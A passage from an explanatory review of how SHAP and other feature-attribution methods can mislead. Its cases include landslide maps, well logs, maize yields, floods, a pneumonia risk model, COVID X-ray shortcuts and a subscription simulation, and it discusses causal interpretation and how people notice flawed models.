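Saliency agreed best with the plain tangent linear model, and SHAP with the averaged version. With the matching reference, the signs agreed in 90 to 100% of cases, leaving out the smallest effects. Effect sizes had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, except for one version of LRP. With a reference meant for another kind of method, sign agreement fell to 65–76% and the correlation of sizes to 0.19–0.33. A physicist who compared SHAP values directly with known sensitivities could therefore find many signs that look wrong even if the network and SHAP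 were both working well.

The reference for SHAP is not quite exact because it uses the formula for integrated gradients, which can differ from the Shapley value when features interact. Calculating Shapley values from the Lorenz equations themselves would be a stricter test. With three variables and a single baseline state, this would take only eight runs per explanation.

### Good forecasts with poor explanations

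The explanations agreed least with the physics inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. The researchers measured how unevenly the dynamics stretch small disturbances in different directions. This unevenness is greatest between the lobes. As it increased, explanations from six of the seven methods came closer to their matching reference, with rank correlations between unevenness and explanation error of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors grew slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

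The researchers attribute this to errors growing slowly inside a lobe, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. Forecasting is harder between the lobes, but the network had learned the main direction in which disturbances grow.

The measure of explanation error may exaggerate the contrast. It compares the overall pattern of the nine numbers, so when a few large effects dominate, mistakes in the small ones barely affect the score. This makes a good score easier to reach between the lobes. Even so, a network that explains 99.99% of the variance did not have equally realistic slopes everywhere, and someone who looked only at forecast errors would have expected the opposite pattern.

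Nobody has tested whether operational weather models have the same gap, but researchers have compared some AI weather models with conventional ones. According to the Lorenz study's review, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that, for the storm Xynthia, an AI model and a physics-based model were both most sensitive to the same narrow filament of moist air. By contrast, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts global weather, overestimated the effect of moisture by about a factor of ten and lacked the sensitivity to upstream conditions that physics predicts. The slopes were numerically exact, so the error came from the model and not the explanation method. Both studies used another forecasting model as the reference, which only approximates the atmosphere.

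### From synthetic maps to tables of field data

Models such as the ones for Christchurch use a table with a few features instead of a map with hundreds of cells, which removes one source of error. Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly for tree models, so the noise that affected Deep SHAP need not arise. The accuracy of the attributions still depends on the choice of value function and on how closely the model matches nature.

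Known-answer benchmarks also exist for tables, but they often define the truth in ways that make SHAP hard to judge. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that many of them supply only one overall ranking of features, which cannot be used to check the explanation of a single case. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does supply a truth for each case, using artificial tables with 20 features and 5,000 rows. For non-linear data, it defines a feature's true attribution as the slope times the feature's value, which is not what SHAP calculates. For the function $x_1^2+x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, SHAP gives each feature 1, which adds up to the output of 2. The slope times the value is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so SHAP would get a lower score even though its calculation was correct. For linear data the two definitions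 agree, but the benchmark uses absolute values, so it cannot detect an attribution with the wrong sign.

The ocean benchmark is also much easier than field data. Its targets have no measurement error, its features include every cause, and the network was trained on 900,000 examples. The first Christchurch model had 6,505 sites, no soil data and doubtful labels in one area. In the two-cell example, label errors on that scale could easily hide the 1% of variance that separates the true formula from the wrong ones. However, the Christchurch model had only five features, so there were fewer near-duplicates that a model could use in place of one another. A correlation of 0.8 on synthetic maps therefore doesn't tell us how accurate SHAP is on tabular field data.

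Tests on field data have to use a weaker reference. Mohammadi and Aslansefat's method, Geo-SMILE, replaces features with their median values and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in prediction. They applied it to an XGBoost model that predicts monthly crime in Hull, England, from 30 features. An expert had listed the ten features most relevant to crime before the test. Geo-SMILE's top ten included seven of them, where about three would be expected by chance. They did not score SHAP, and this test could not have established its accuracy, because the expert's list describes crime rather than the model. A method that correctly reported the model's reliance on a feature missing from the list would score lower.

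Mohammadi and Aslansefat call for controlled spatial benchmarks in which the model's true responses are known. A useful benchmark for a case like Christchurch would keep the real site locations and shaking, generate ground failure from a known formula, hide the soil data and corrupt some labels. Researchers could then measure how often an accurate model learns to predict less ground failure under stronger shaking, and whether SHAP shows this.

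## Where have such conflicts appeared in the earth sciences?

With field data, scientists notice a physically wrong relationship only if they know the subject well or look for one. Besides the Christchurch model, published cases involve landslide maps, borehole measurements, maize yields and river floods. Some of these studies used SHAP, and the others used different methods to examine what their models had learned.

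### Landslide maps that learned where people had looked

A landslide susceptibility map estimates how likely each slope is to fail. The model behind it learns from an inventory of known landslides and from features such as steepness, rock type and land cover. But people only record the landslides they notice. Omar and Ugaas (2026), in *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories*, point out that reporting is easier near roads and towns and under clear skies, so a model trained on an inventory learns patterns in reporting as well as the landslide hazard.

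Steger, Brenning and colleagues (2015), in *Why a high statistical performance cannot be equated with a high plausibility*, compared 16 landslide models of the same 1,354 km² of Lower Austria, combining four algorithms with two landslide inventories, one more complete than the other, and two sets of features. All 16 did about equally well on held-out data, but their maps differed considerably. The full account of the study, *Exploring discrepancies between quantitative validation results and the geomorphic plausibility* (2016), reports that the highest-scoring maps had relationships that conflict with how slopes are known to fail.

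A landslide model can learn a gap in the inventory when a feature coincides with that gap. The training and held-out landslides come from the same inventory, so a model that has learned the gap predicts the held-out landslides better. In a study of 16 models, researchers found implausible relationships by examining the data, each feature's effect on the odds of a landslide, and the patterns on the maps. Their most plausible map came from an accurate inventory and features that did not directly describe a gap, though they considered none of the models free of bias.

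Nobody knows which landslides are missing from a real inventory, so Steger's group later created gaps deliberately, in work that Omar and Ugaas review. The group took 591 mapped landslides from a smaller area of Lower Austria and deleted 80% of those in forests. In a logistic regression that then included land cover among its features, forest reduced the estimated odds of a landslide to about a tenth. This model scored very well on held-out landslides from the depleted inventory but did badly at locating the original ones.

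Leaving out land cover caused a different error. Forests in the area tend to grow on steeper slopes, so the missing forest landslides made steepness look less dangerous. Ten extra degrees of slope multiplied the odds of a landslide by 7.3 in the original data and by 5.0 in the depleted data.

The group also deleted landslides from certain municipalities, which happened to be drier than the rest. Before the deletions, an extra 50 millimetres of annual rainfall multiplied the odds of a landslide by 0.92, which is almost no effect. Afterwards, it multiplied them by 1.86. An expert would probably have accepted this result because rain does trigger landslides, but here the deletions had produced it.

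Another of the group's studies used landslide records from South Tyrol in northern Italy, which cover landslides that caused damage or threatened infrastructure but omit those in remote places. The researchers tried to correct for this bias by training the model with features that describe it, then removing their effect when drawing the map. According to Omar and Ugaas, the corrected model had a median AUC of only about 0.6. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen landslide location above a randomly chosen location without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC may be low partly because the test landslides had the same bias, which would lower the score of a model that corrected for it.

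Steger's group concluded that good predictions from biased records do not justify claims about what causes landslides. But when they deliberately kept the bias in a model, it accurately predicted where damaging landslides occur, which is useful to a road authority. Closeness to infrastructure helps predict where a landslide would do damage, even though it is a misleading sign of an unstable slope.

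This Austrian and Italian work predates the routine use of SHAP in the field. It concerns relationships inside the models rather than attributions, but a faithful attribution would have shown the same relationships.

### A landslide model with SHAP

Buchauer, Sapena and colleagues (2026), in *Landslide susceptibility mapping with explainable AI techniques*, encountered the inventory problem in a study that did use SHAP. They divided Bavaria into 317,788 slopes, bounded by ridges and drainage lines, and described each with 84 features. Their inventory held more than 11,000 landslides, nearly all from the state's environment agency. A neural network trained on most of the slopes reached an AUC of 0.953 on a random fifth held out for testing.

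The agency had concentrated its surveys on the Alps and the Franconian Jura, a range of hills further north. In mid-2024, after Buchauer and colleagues downloaded their data, the agency added records of 802 landslides. Most of these landslides were old, and most lay in districts with few earlier records. The network had wrongly given many of these places a low susceptibility. The random test had not revealed this because, in those districts, the test slopes lacked records just as the training slopes did.

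SHAP showed that geology, soil properties and uneven terrain strongly influenced the predictions. All three are recognised causes of landslides, which makes the ranking plausible. But a rock type that occurs mainly in the Alps also marks a slope as belonging to a heavily surveyed region. The network may have used geology both as a cause of landslides and as a marker of survey effort, and a SHAP value combines the two in one number. The added landslides show that the map is wrong in some districts, but not which feature is responsible.

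Omar and Ugaas measured how much damage a known reporting bias, the under-reporting of landslides far from roads, can do. They used nearly complete landslide inventories from earthquakes in Japan, Nepal and Haiti. In all three, places with landslides were further from roads than places without. In Nepal, the median distance was 0.66 kilometres for places with landslides and 0.33 kilometres for the others. They then simulated observers who mostly missed remote landslides, so that the records covered only 18 to 41% of the places with landslides.

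A standard neural network trained on the Japanese and Nepalese records greatly underestimated landslide risk in remote areas. The ratio of its predicted landslide rate in the most remote quarter of the terrain to that in the least remote quarter was typically only 6 to 17% of the true ratio. In Nepal its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.86 for a network trained on the complete inventory. A SHAP plot of such a model would presumably show risk falling with distance from a road. An engineer might find that reasonable, since cutting a road into a slope can destabilise it.

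Setting the road features to their average when drawing the map raised the AUC in Nepal to about 0.81 but lowered it slightly in Japan. The correction is therefore no substitute for finding out how the inventory was compiled.

### Clay content without gamma rays

In the landslide cases, the models predicted their own test data well. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Well Logs Guided by Rock Physics* (2025), a study of four wells in the Dutch North Sea, describes models that failed on their test data and still produced SHAP values. A well log is a series of measurements taken down a borehole. The researchers tried to predict the share of clay in the rock from the other logs, using a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and linear regression.

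Clay usually contains radioactive potassium, uranium and thorium, so clayey rock tends to emit more gamma rays. When the models included the gamma-ray log as a feature, SHAP ranked it first, and the other features contributed little. The neural network was an exception until the researchers trained it to handle noise. They took the overall result as evidence that the algorithms had followed the cause-and-effect relationships of rock physics.

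This agreement is partly circular, because the clay values were not measurements. The researchers had calculated them from the gamma-ray log:

$$I=\frac{G-20}{140-20},\qquad V=0.083\,(2^{3.7I}-1)$$

Here $G$ is the gamma-ray reading in standard units and $V$ is the share of clay. A reading of 80 gives $I=0.5$ and $V\approx0.22$, or 22% clay, regardless of the other logs. A model given the gamma-ray log therefore only had to learn this formula. The model's ranking of gamma rays first shows that it did, which is a reasonable check on the software and the training but adds nothing to our knowledge of rock.

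The paper also calls the gamma-ray log the physical trigger of clay content, but in the ground the clay produces the radiation. Clay content depends on the gamma-ray log only in the dataset, where it is calculated from the log.

The researchers then left out the gamma-ray log. Clay content correlated only weakly with the four remaining features, which included the acoustic log, a record of how long sound takes to travel through the rock. The researchers trained on three wells and tested on the fourth. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the target's average in the test data, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

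| Model without gamma rays | $R^2$ on the test well |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −1.51 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.92 |
| Neural network | −0.98 |

Some of this failure comes from a difference in clay content, which was 5 to 30% in the training wells and 2.5 to 20% in the test well. But even when the researchers tuned the models and tested them on held-out parts of the three training wells, the average $R^2$ was at most 0.12.

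SHAP nevertheless gave the four remaining features roughly equal importance, with the acoustic log slightly ahead in every model except the linear regression. The researchers describe this as seemingly irrational and in stark conflict with rock physics, but we should expect it from local accuracy. The models' predictions still varied with depth, and without the gamma-ray log, SHAP had to attribute that variation to the other features. SHAP may have described the models accurately even though they had learned almost nothing about clay.

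The SHAP values were also unstable. Tuning the models hardly improved their accuracy but noticeably changed the sizes and relative importance of the values. A geologist who looked only at a SHAP plot could have built a theory about sound and clay on it, which checking the $R^2$ first would have prevented.

### Sunlight three months before sowing

A good accuracy score can also mislead if the test is too easy. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, using maize yields from LPJmL, a model that simulates crop growth from daily weather. Because the yields were simulated, they knew which mechanisms had produced the data. They studied permutation importance (the accuracy lost when a feature is shuffled) and did not test SHAP.

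The model was a random forest trained to predict how far each year's yield departed from the local trend. It had 37 features: monthly rainfall, temperature and solar radiation from three months before sowing to seven months after, and seven indicators of conditions such as unusually warm days. The training data covered 54 years and about 1.5 million combinations of place and year.

They estimated accuracy with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. $R^2$ was 0.82 with 20 random folds, but 0.40 on years and regions that they had kept entirely separate. Random folds make the test easy because a place in the test fold usually has neighbours in the training data with almost the same weather in the same year.

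The choice of folds also changed the explanation. With random folds, radiation in the third month before sowing ranked fifth of the 37 features, above radiation in any month of the growing season. Weather before sowing can affect maize through the water and heat stored in the soil, but radiation drives photosynthesis while the plant is growing. Sweet and colleagues therefore considered the ranking implausible. When they put data with similar climates in the same fold, radiation in the third month before sowing fell to the bottom third, and radiation in the third month after sowing ranked fifth.

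Changing the folds altered only about 5% of each training set, so the forests were nearly identical in the two cases. But the climate-based folds tested each forest on a climate unlike those it had trained on. The researchers suspect that early radiation helped only through accidental patterns in familiar climates, which would explain why shuffling it reduced accuracy only a little in an unfamiliar one. When they removed all three features for that month and retrained, accuracy on the separate years and regions rose slightly, which supports this explanation.

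The researchers also considered whether shuffling had created impossible weather, such as frost days in a season whose lowest temperature was well above freezing. Climate-based folds produce fewer such combinations. But when they used more realistic replacement values with random folds, the ranking stayed much the same, so impossible weather was probably not the cause.

A more realistic accuracy estimate did not guarantee a more plausible explanation. Putting whole years in separate folds gave a lower estimate than random folds did, but the features ranked almost the same (a correlation of 0.99). Random folds gave the most consistent importances from fold to fold but the least plausible ranking, so that consistency was not a good reason to trust the ranking.

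SHAP would probably not have shown the same change. Permutation importance depends on whether a feature helps the model predict correctly, whereas SHAP measures only how the feature changes the model's output. If nearly identical forests all used early radiation, SHAP would assign it importance whichever folds the researchers chose. Sweet and colleagues acknowledge that the importances from random folds may describe the forest accurately, and that someone looking for faults in the model may prefer them. The importances from climate-based folds are more useful for learning about maize.

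### Coordinates that predict floods

Latitude and longitude can predict the size of a flood without physically affecting it. In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on winter floods in 134 British catchments (areas of land that drain into a river) that people have altered little. The models predicted peak daily flow divided by catchment area. The researchers used floods from 1969 to 2010 for training and floods from 2011 to 2021 for testing, and added groups of features in stages to see what each group contributed.

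The national model had an $R^2$ of 0.66 with only latitude and longitude as inputs, and 0.84 with weather, rainfall and catchment properties as well. A catchment's coordinates never change, so the coordinates-only model must have predicted the same peak for every flood in that catchment. Its skill came entirely from differences in typical flood size between catchments. It could learn these differences because the data were split by date, which allows the same catchments to appear in both the training and the test data.

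Ford and colleagues called the coordinates spatial proxies and dropped them before the final analysis, along with the weather patterns and some overlapping features. $R^2$ barely changed, at 0.83. The final model's SHAP results look physically sensible. Wetter climates and heavier rain raise the predicted flood, and the most important feature is the aridity index, a measure of how dry the climate is.

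The aridity index may partly substitute for the coordinates. It too is fixed for each catchment, and Ford and colleagues note that it captures broad geographical differences that latitude and longitude may have represented earlier. Its influence is easier to justify physically, since persistently wet ground turns more rain into runoff. But its top rank doesn't show how much of that influence comes from wetness and how much from other properties of the wetter catchments.

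Accuracy was also much lower within individual catchments. The model for south-west Britain had an $R^2$ above 0.8 when all its catchments were pooled, but in single catchments it ranged from −0.94 to 0.69. A national ranking of features therefore helps explain why floods are larger in some places more than why one flood is larger than another in the same river.

The baseflow index is a less clear-cut case than the coordinates. It measures how much of a river's flow comes from slow sources such as groundwater. In *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, written for the European Geosciences Union, Ford distinguishes the index from latitude and longitude because it summarises meaningful hydrological behaviour. For example, rain that soaks into chalk reaches the river slowly, and the index reflects this. But the index only describes how a river behaves and does not itself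 act on the river. It ranked higher in central, eastern and south-eastern England, where groundwater matters more, but the models there were among the least accurate.

Weather patterns also looked less important in the study than a meteorologist would expect. Low-pressure patterns were common on flood days, and one of them accounted for 19% of those days nationally. Yet adding weather patterns to the coordinates generally did not improve the predictions. Ford and colleagues suggest that the patterns are too broad to capture local floods. The choice of cases may also matter. Every case in the data was a flood, so the model never had to distinguish stormy days with floods from calm days without them, and a weather pattern can make floods much more likely without helping to predict their size.

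Ford writes that the most important features could change when she added predictors, changed the geographical scale or used another method of interpretation. Adding features in stages makes this instability visible but doesn't remove it. A single SHAP plot of the complete model could not have shown that two coordinates were enough for an $R^2$ of 0.66.

### How common are these conflicts?

The four cases have different causes, and the usual accuracy check was not equally useful in all of them.

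| Case | Result of the usual accuracy check | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Landslides | High, sometimes highest for the least plausible maps | Knowledge of how people had compiled the records, and landslides added later |
| Clay content | Very poor without gamma rays | Deliberately leaving out the decisive feature |
| Maize | Good with random folds, much worse for new years and regions | Known mechanisms in the simulated data |
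| Floods | Fairly good from coordinates alone | Adding features in stages |

The SHAP trend for peak ground acceleration in Christchurch is more plainly wrong than any documented in these other studies. The early landslide work and the maize study did not use SHAP. The faulty predictions in Bavaria are well documented, but no particular attribution has been shown to be wrong. The flood study removed its most obvious proxies before presenting its final SHAP results.

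We can't estimate how often such conflicts occur from four cases, particularly since nobody drew them at random. Studies like these make the problem look common because the researchers were looking for it. Steger and colleagues set out to test whether models with high scores could produce implausible maps, the well-log researchers created their conflict by removing a feature, and the maize researchers were studying how the testing method affects explanations.

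Such conflicts can go unnoticed or unreported for other reasons too. A scientist who sees an absurd relationship may drop the feature or retrain the model and publish only the sensible result. Many others may never compare their attributions with known mechanisms. And if biased records produce a false but plausible relationship, as they did for rainfall in Austria, scientists won't see a conflict.

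Counts of biased datasets are slightly more informative but still inconclusive. Omar and Ugaas cite a review by Malamud and colleagues that found an excess of landslides near roads in only 3 of 12 inventories. Three real landslide inventories from the Nepal earthquake were biased by the steepness of the terrain, not by distance from roads. Even a well-known bias is therefore absent from some datasets, which may have other biases. To estimate how often models learn physically wrong relationships, researchers would have to choose published models without knowing their results, write down the expected direction of each feature's effect, and check every model in the sample.

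## What goes wrong when people act on a misleading attribution?

The EBM trained on the Christchurch data predicts lower risk where groundwater is very shallow. An insurer could use this model to estimate losses from a repeat of the February 2011 earthquake, and the estimates might be good, because most of the sites with very shallow groundwater stayed in place. But an engineer who raised the water table to protect a house would make liquefaction more likely, and a scientist who published the model's groundwater curve as evidence that shallow groundwater stabilises soil would be wrong.

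Deploying a model works if the relationships it learned, causal or not, still hold where people use it, including after its predictions start to influence what they do. Changing a feature in the world works only if the feature affects the target. Publishing a ranking as a finding requires the relationship to exist beyond one model and one dataset, in the sense the paper claims. A SHAP value helps with all three by describing how the model's output depends on the feature, but it doesn't show whether that dependence will last, is causal or would appear in other data.

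### A model that would have sent asthma patients home

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned rules that people could read, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

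Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. When the team asked them about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project. In their view, most asthmatic patients had probably gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The features included no record of treatment, so a model could only attribute the benefit to asthma. For the same reason, no one could confirm the doctors' explanation from the 46 features, although it is convincing.

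Suppose, using invented numbers, an asthmatic patient's risk of dying is 20% with ordinary care and 6% in intensive care, while other patients' risk is 11%. If every asthmatic patient in the data received intensive care, an accurate model predicts 6% for them. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would send the asthmatic patients home first, depriving them of the care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care.

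The team rejected the neural networks before the planned clinical trial, so the networks harmed nobody. The team had not looked inside them, but assumed that they had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the feature, but worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing the weight.

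Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a transparent model of the same kind as the EBM on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

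They read these effects directly from the model's curves, but SHAP would have shown the same effects. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so for a feature outside the pairwise terms, the height of the curve equals the feature's SHAP value, computed with independent filling and the training data as background.

Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as neutral, which still underestimates the risk if asthma is dangerous without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but if few asthmatic patients went without that care, there is too little data to estimate by how much. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also features and may carry part of the same effect.

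Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and asthmatic patients receive more care. He says the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Shortcuts that fail in the next hospital or laboratory

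Acting on the pneumonia model would have made it wrong. A model can also fail just because someone uses it in a new place. This happened with the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues tested, which relied partly on the left and right markers in chest X-rays.

The researchers wanted to know whether the problem was limited to one network. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they designed a model representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. Maps of the influential image regions often highlighted the corners of the image or the diaphragm as well as the markers, according to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021). These attributions were misleading about the disease, but they gave a good reason not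 to deploy the models.

Training models on images from a single region didn't fix the problem. The researchers expected fewer differences there between the sources of the infected and uninfected images, but the models lost a similar amount of performance on external data.

Differences in timing can cause the same problem. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 X-rays, taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Any change in equipment or image processing between the two periods could let a model identify the diagnosis without using any information about the lungs.

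There is little evidence that these models harmed patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on a laboratory test.

In a recent case from materials science, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases, alpha and beta, in the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V from X-ray diffraction data. In X-ray diffraction, a crystal scatters a beam into sharp peaks, called Bragg reflections, whose positions and relative strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged. *Communications Materials* published the study on October 19, 2026, and Radar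 Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes the result.

Both networks first trained on ordinary photographs, and one then trained on simulated diffraction patterns as well. The researchers fine-tuned both on just 250 experimental patterns. The two were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but the network trained on simulations used the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise.

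Noise could predict an alloy's composition if, for example, a laboratory had measured samples of similar composition in the same session. A new detector or a different exposure time would then change the prediction even though the metal was the same. Simulation can avoid this problem because the phases determine the peaks and there are no laboratory practices for the model to learn. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier generated simulated patterns for the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

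Mehdi and colleagues' conclusion is more credible because they used robustness tests as well as attention maps. If a map highlights noise, the fault may lie in the map rather than the model. *SPEAR* (2026) warns that explanations of diffraction models often point to the wrong part of the data or follow signal strength instead of the relevant peaks. A robustness test alters the input and measures how much the prediction worsens, so it doesn't depend on the map.

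Using the background isn't always a mistake, either. *Explainable machine learning for diffraction patterns* (2023) describes a network that separated images with diffraction from a crystal from images without it. The network encoded both the peaks and the background. Images without crystal diffraction contain little except background, so the background is legitimate evidence for this task.

### Choosing what to change

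In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, SHAP ranked the discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported as the three most important features. A manager who wanted more renewals might start with these. But ad spending and bug reports have no effect on renewal, and a discount has the opposite effect to the one its SHAP trend suggests.

The program that generates the customers shows how heavily their unmeasured need for the product outweighs the discount. It calculates the log-odds of renewal as

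$$1.26\times\text{need}+0.35\times\text{discount}+\text{other terms}$$

where need is a score with a standard deviation of about 1 and the discount is a fraction of the price. Compare a customer whose need is 0 with one whose need is −1. The sales staff offer the second customer a discount that is larger by 5.8 percentage points on average. This raises the log-odds by 0.02, but the lower need reduces them by 1.26, about 60 times as much.

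A company that believed the SHAP trend would cut its discounts and lose a few customers. But suppose raising the discount from 10% to 30% increases a customer's chance of renewing from 30% to 31.5%. The larger discount would still reduce average revenue per customer from 27% of the full price to about 22%, because the company would lose far more on each sale than it gained from the extra renewals. To choose an action, the manager needs to know the size of the causal effect as well as its direction.

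Adjusting for confounders can supply both if the data are good enough. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning for ad spending, which requires a record of every confounder and some random variation in ad spending that the confounders don't explain. If usage and upgrades determined ad spending exactly, the analyst couldn't compare similar customers who received different amounts of advertising.

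The same method estimated a large negative effect for discounts, where the confounder is unrecorded, even after adjusting for every other recorded feature. An analyst who trusted the adjustment would have made the same mistake as someone reading the SHAP plot, probably with more confidence.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. In the simulation, one more sales call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through the interaction it creates with the customer, and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. An analyst who holds the number of interactions fixed misses the 0.105, because that part of the effect comes through the added interaction. Leaving interactions out of the model brought its SHAP values for sales calls closer to the true effect.

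An estimate of ad spending's effect should therefore adjust for usage, but an estimate of sales calls' effect should not adjust for interactions. The clustering in SHAP's bar plot shows that the variables in each pair contain overlapping information, but analysts need knowledge of the business to tell which one influences the other. When analysts are unsure, Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to adjust, because leaving out a confounder tends to create false effects, whereas adjusting too much tends to hide or divide real ones. The exception is a collider, since adjusting for one can also create a false effect.

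SHAP did get the causal effect of the regional economy about right without any adjustment, but the company can't change the economy. A better economy makes renewal more likely, and in the simulation it is independent of everything else that matters.

The company can set discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. But an experiment needs many customers to detect a small effect. If customers start with a 30% chance of renewing, it would need roughly 15,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 31.5%. If the company can't randomise the discount itself, Dillon and colleagues suggest using other sources of partly random variation, such as emails that nudge randomly chosen customers, staggered introductions or strict eligibility limits.

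### Publishing a ranking as a finding

Scientists may never act on a feature ranking themselves, but others may base decisions on what they publish. *Accurate and interpretable prediction of chemical oxygen demand using explainable boosting algorithms* (2026) predicts a measure of organic pollution at two river stations. Because river flow and phosphorus ranked higher at one station, the paper infers that farm runoff may affect it more. At the other station, different features suggest industrial waste. The paper recommends accounting for such differences when managing water quality.

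Runoff is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is

$$|w_i|\times\text{average of }|x_i-\bar{x}_i|$$

Suppose pollution responds to flow in the same way at both stations, but flow fluctuates three times as much at one of them. Flow then gets three times the importance at that station, even if neither river passes a farm. Samples from drains and outlets upstream would test the hypothesis much more directly.

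Rankings can also differ between studies of the same material. *Use of BOIvy Optimization Algorithm-Based Machine Learning Models* (2025) found through a sensitivity analysis that water was the most important feature for the strength of a type of concrete, while an earlier study had found that it was cement. The 2025 paper attributes the disagreement to the order of the data and the training settings. If that is the reason, the rankings reflect the modelling more than the concrete. Engineers have long known that strength depends heavily on the ratio of water to cement, so it may be arbitrary which of the two a model ranks higher.

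Removing a feature with a high Shapley value doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Ma and Tourani (2020) reach this conclusion in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* by relating Shapley values to conditional independence. For instance, if two thermometers give identical readings and a model uses only the first, the first gets all the credit, but a model retrained without it could use the second and be just as accurate.

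In water research, Takefuji (2025), in *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning*, criticises how Maußner and colleagues interpreted SHAP importances from several machine-learning models. He argues that the importances contain model-specific biases, which can misrepresent the relationships between variables, and that no true values exist to check them against. He recommends two rank correlations with p-values instead. Spearman's correlation measures whether high ranks of one variable go with high ranks of another. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of cases that both variables rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders.

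Takefuji is right that importances vary between models and that field data provide no correct answer to check them against. Rank correlations don't depend on a trained model, but they can still be misinterpreted, because a confounder can produce a strong correlation with a tiny p-value. In the subscription data, bug reports would still appear to encourage renewal.

Rank correlations also miss relationships that SHAP can show. Suppose bacteria in a treatment plant work best at a moderate temperature and equally badly when it is too hot or too cold. If the temperatures are spread evenly around the best one, both correlations are zero, even though temperature strongly affects the result. A SHAP dependence plot of a good model would show the peak. The correlations describe the data directly, so they are useful alongside SHAP rather than instead of it.

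Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that using Shapley values to measure feature importance creates mathematical problems, and that solving these requires further assumptions, such as causal ones. Anyone who publishes a feature ranking as a finding about causes therefore has to defend a causal assumption, whichever statistic produced it.

### Do people notice a flawed model?

The asthma rule was easy to question because it was a short sentence about something doctors understood. A SHAP plot is harder to interpret, and a plot for one case can look normal even if the model breaks a physical rule in other cases.

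*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists use such plots. The researchers observed 11 data scientists working with a dataset and model that contained common faults, such as missing ages replaced with an average. The participants used either SHAP or a transparent additive model similar to the EBM. The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same kinds of displays. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Transparency alone was therefore not enough to make people notice faults. But the participants were experts in data, not in the dataset's subject, so the study doesn't show how often a seismologist or a doctor would miss a physically wrong trend.

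In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the breathing failure in a series of written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen group also saw an explanation, a heat map of the X-ray regions that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps could highlight regions that had nothing to do with the disease.

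| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

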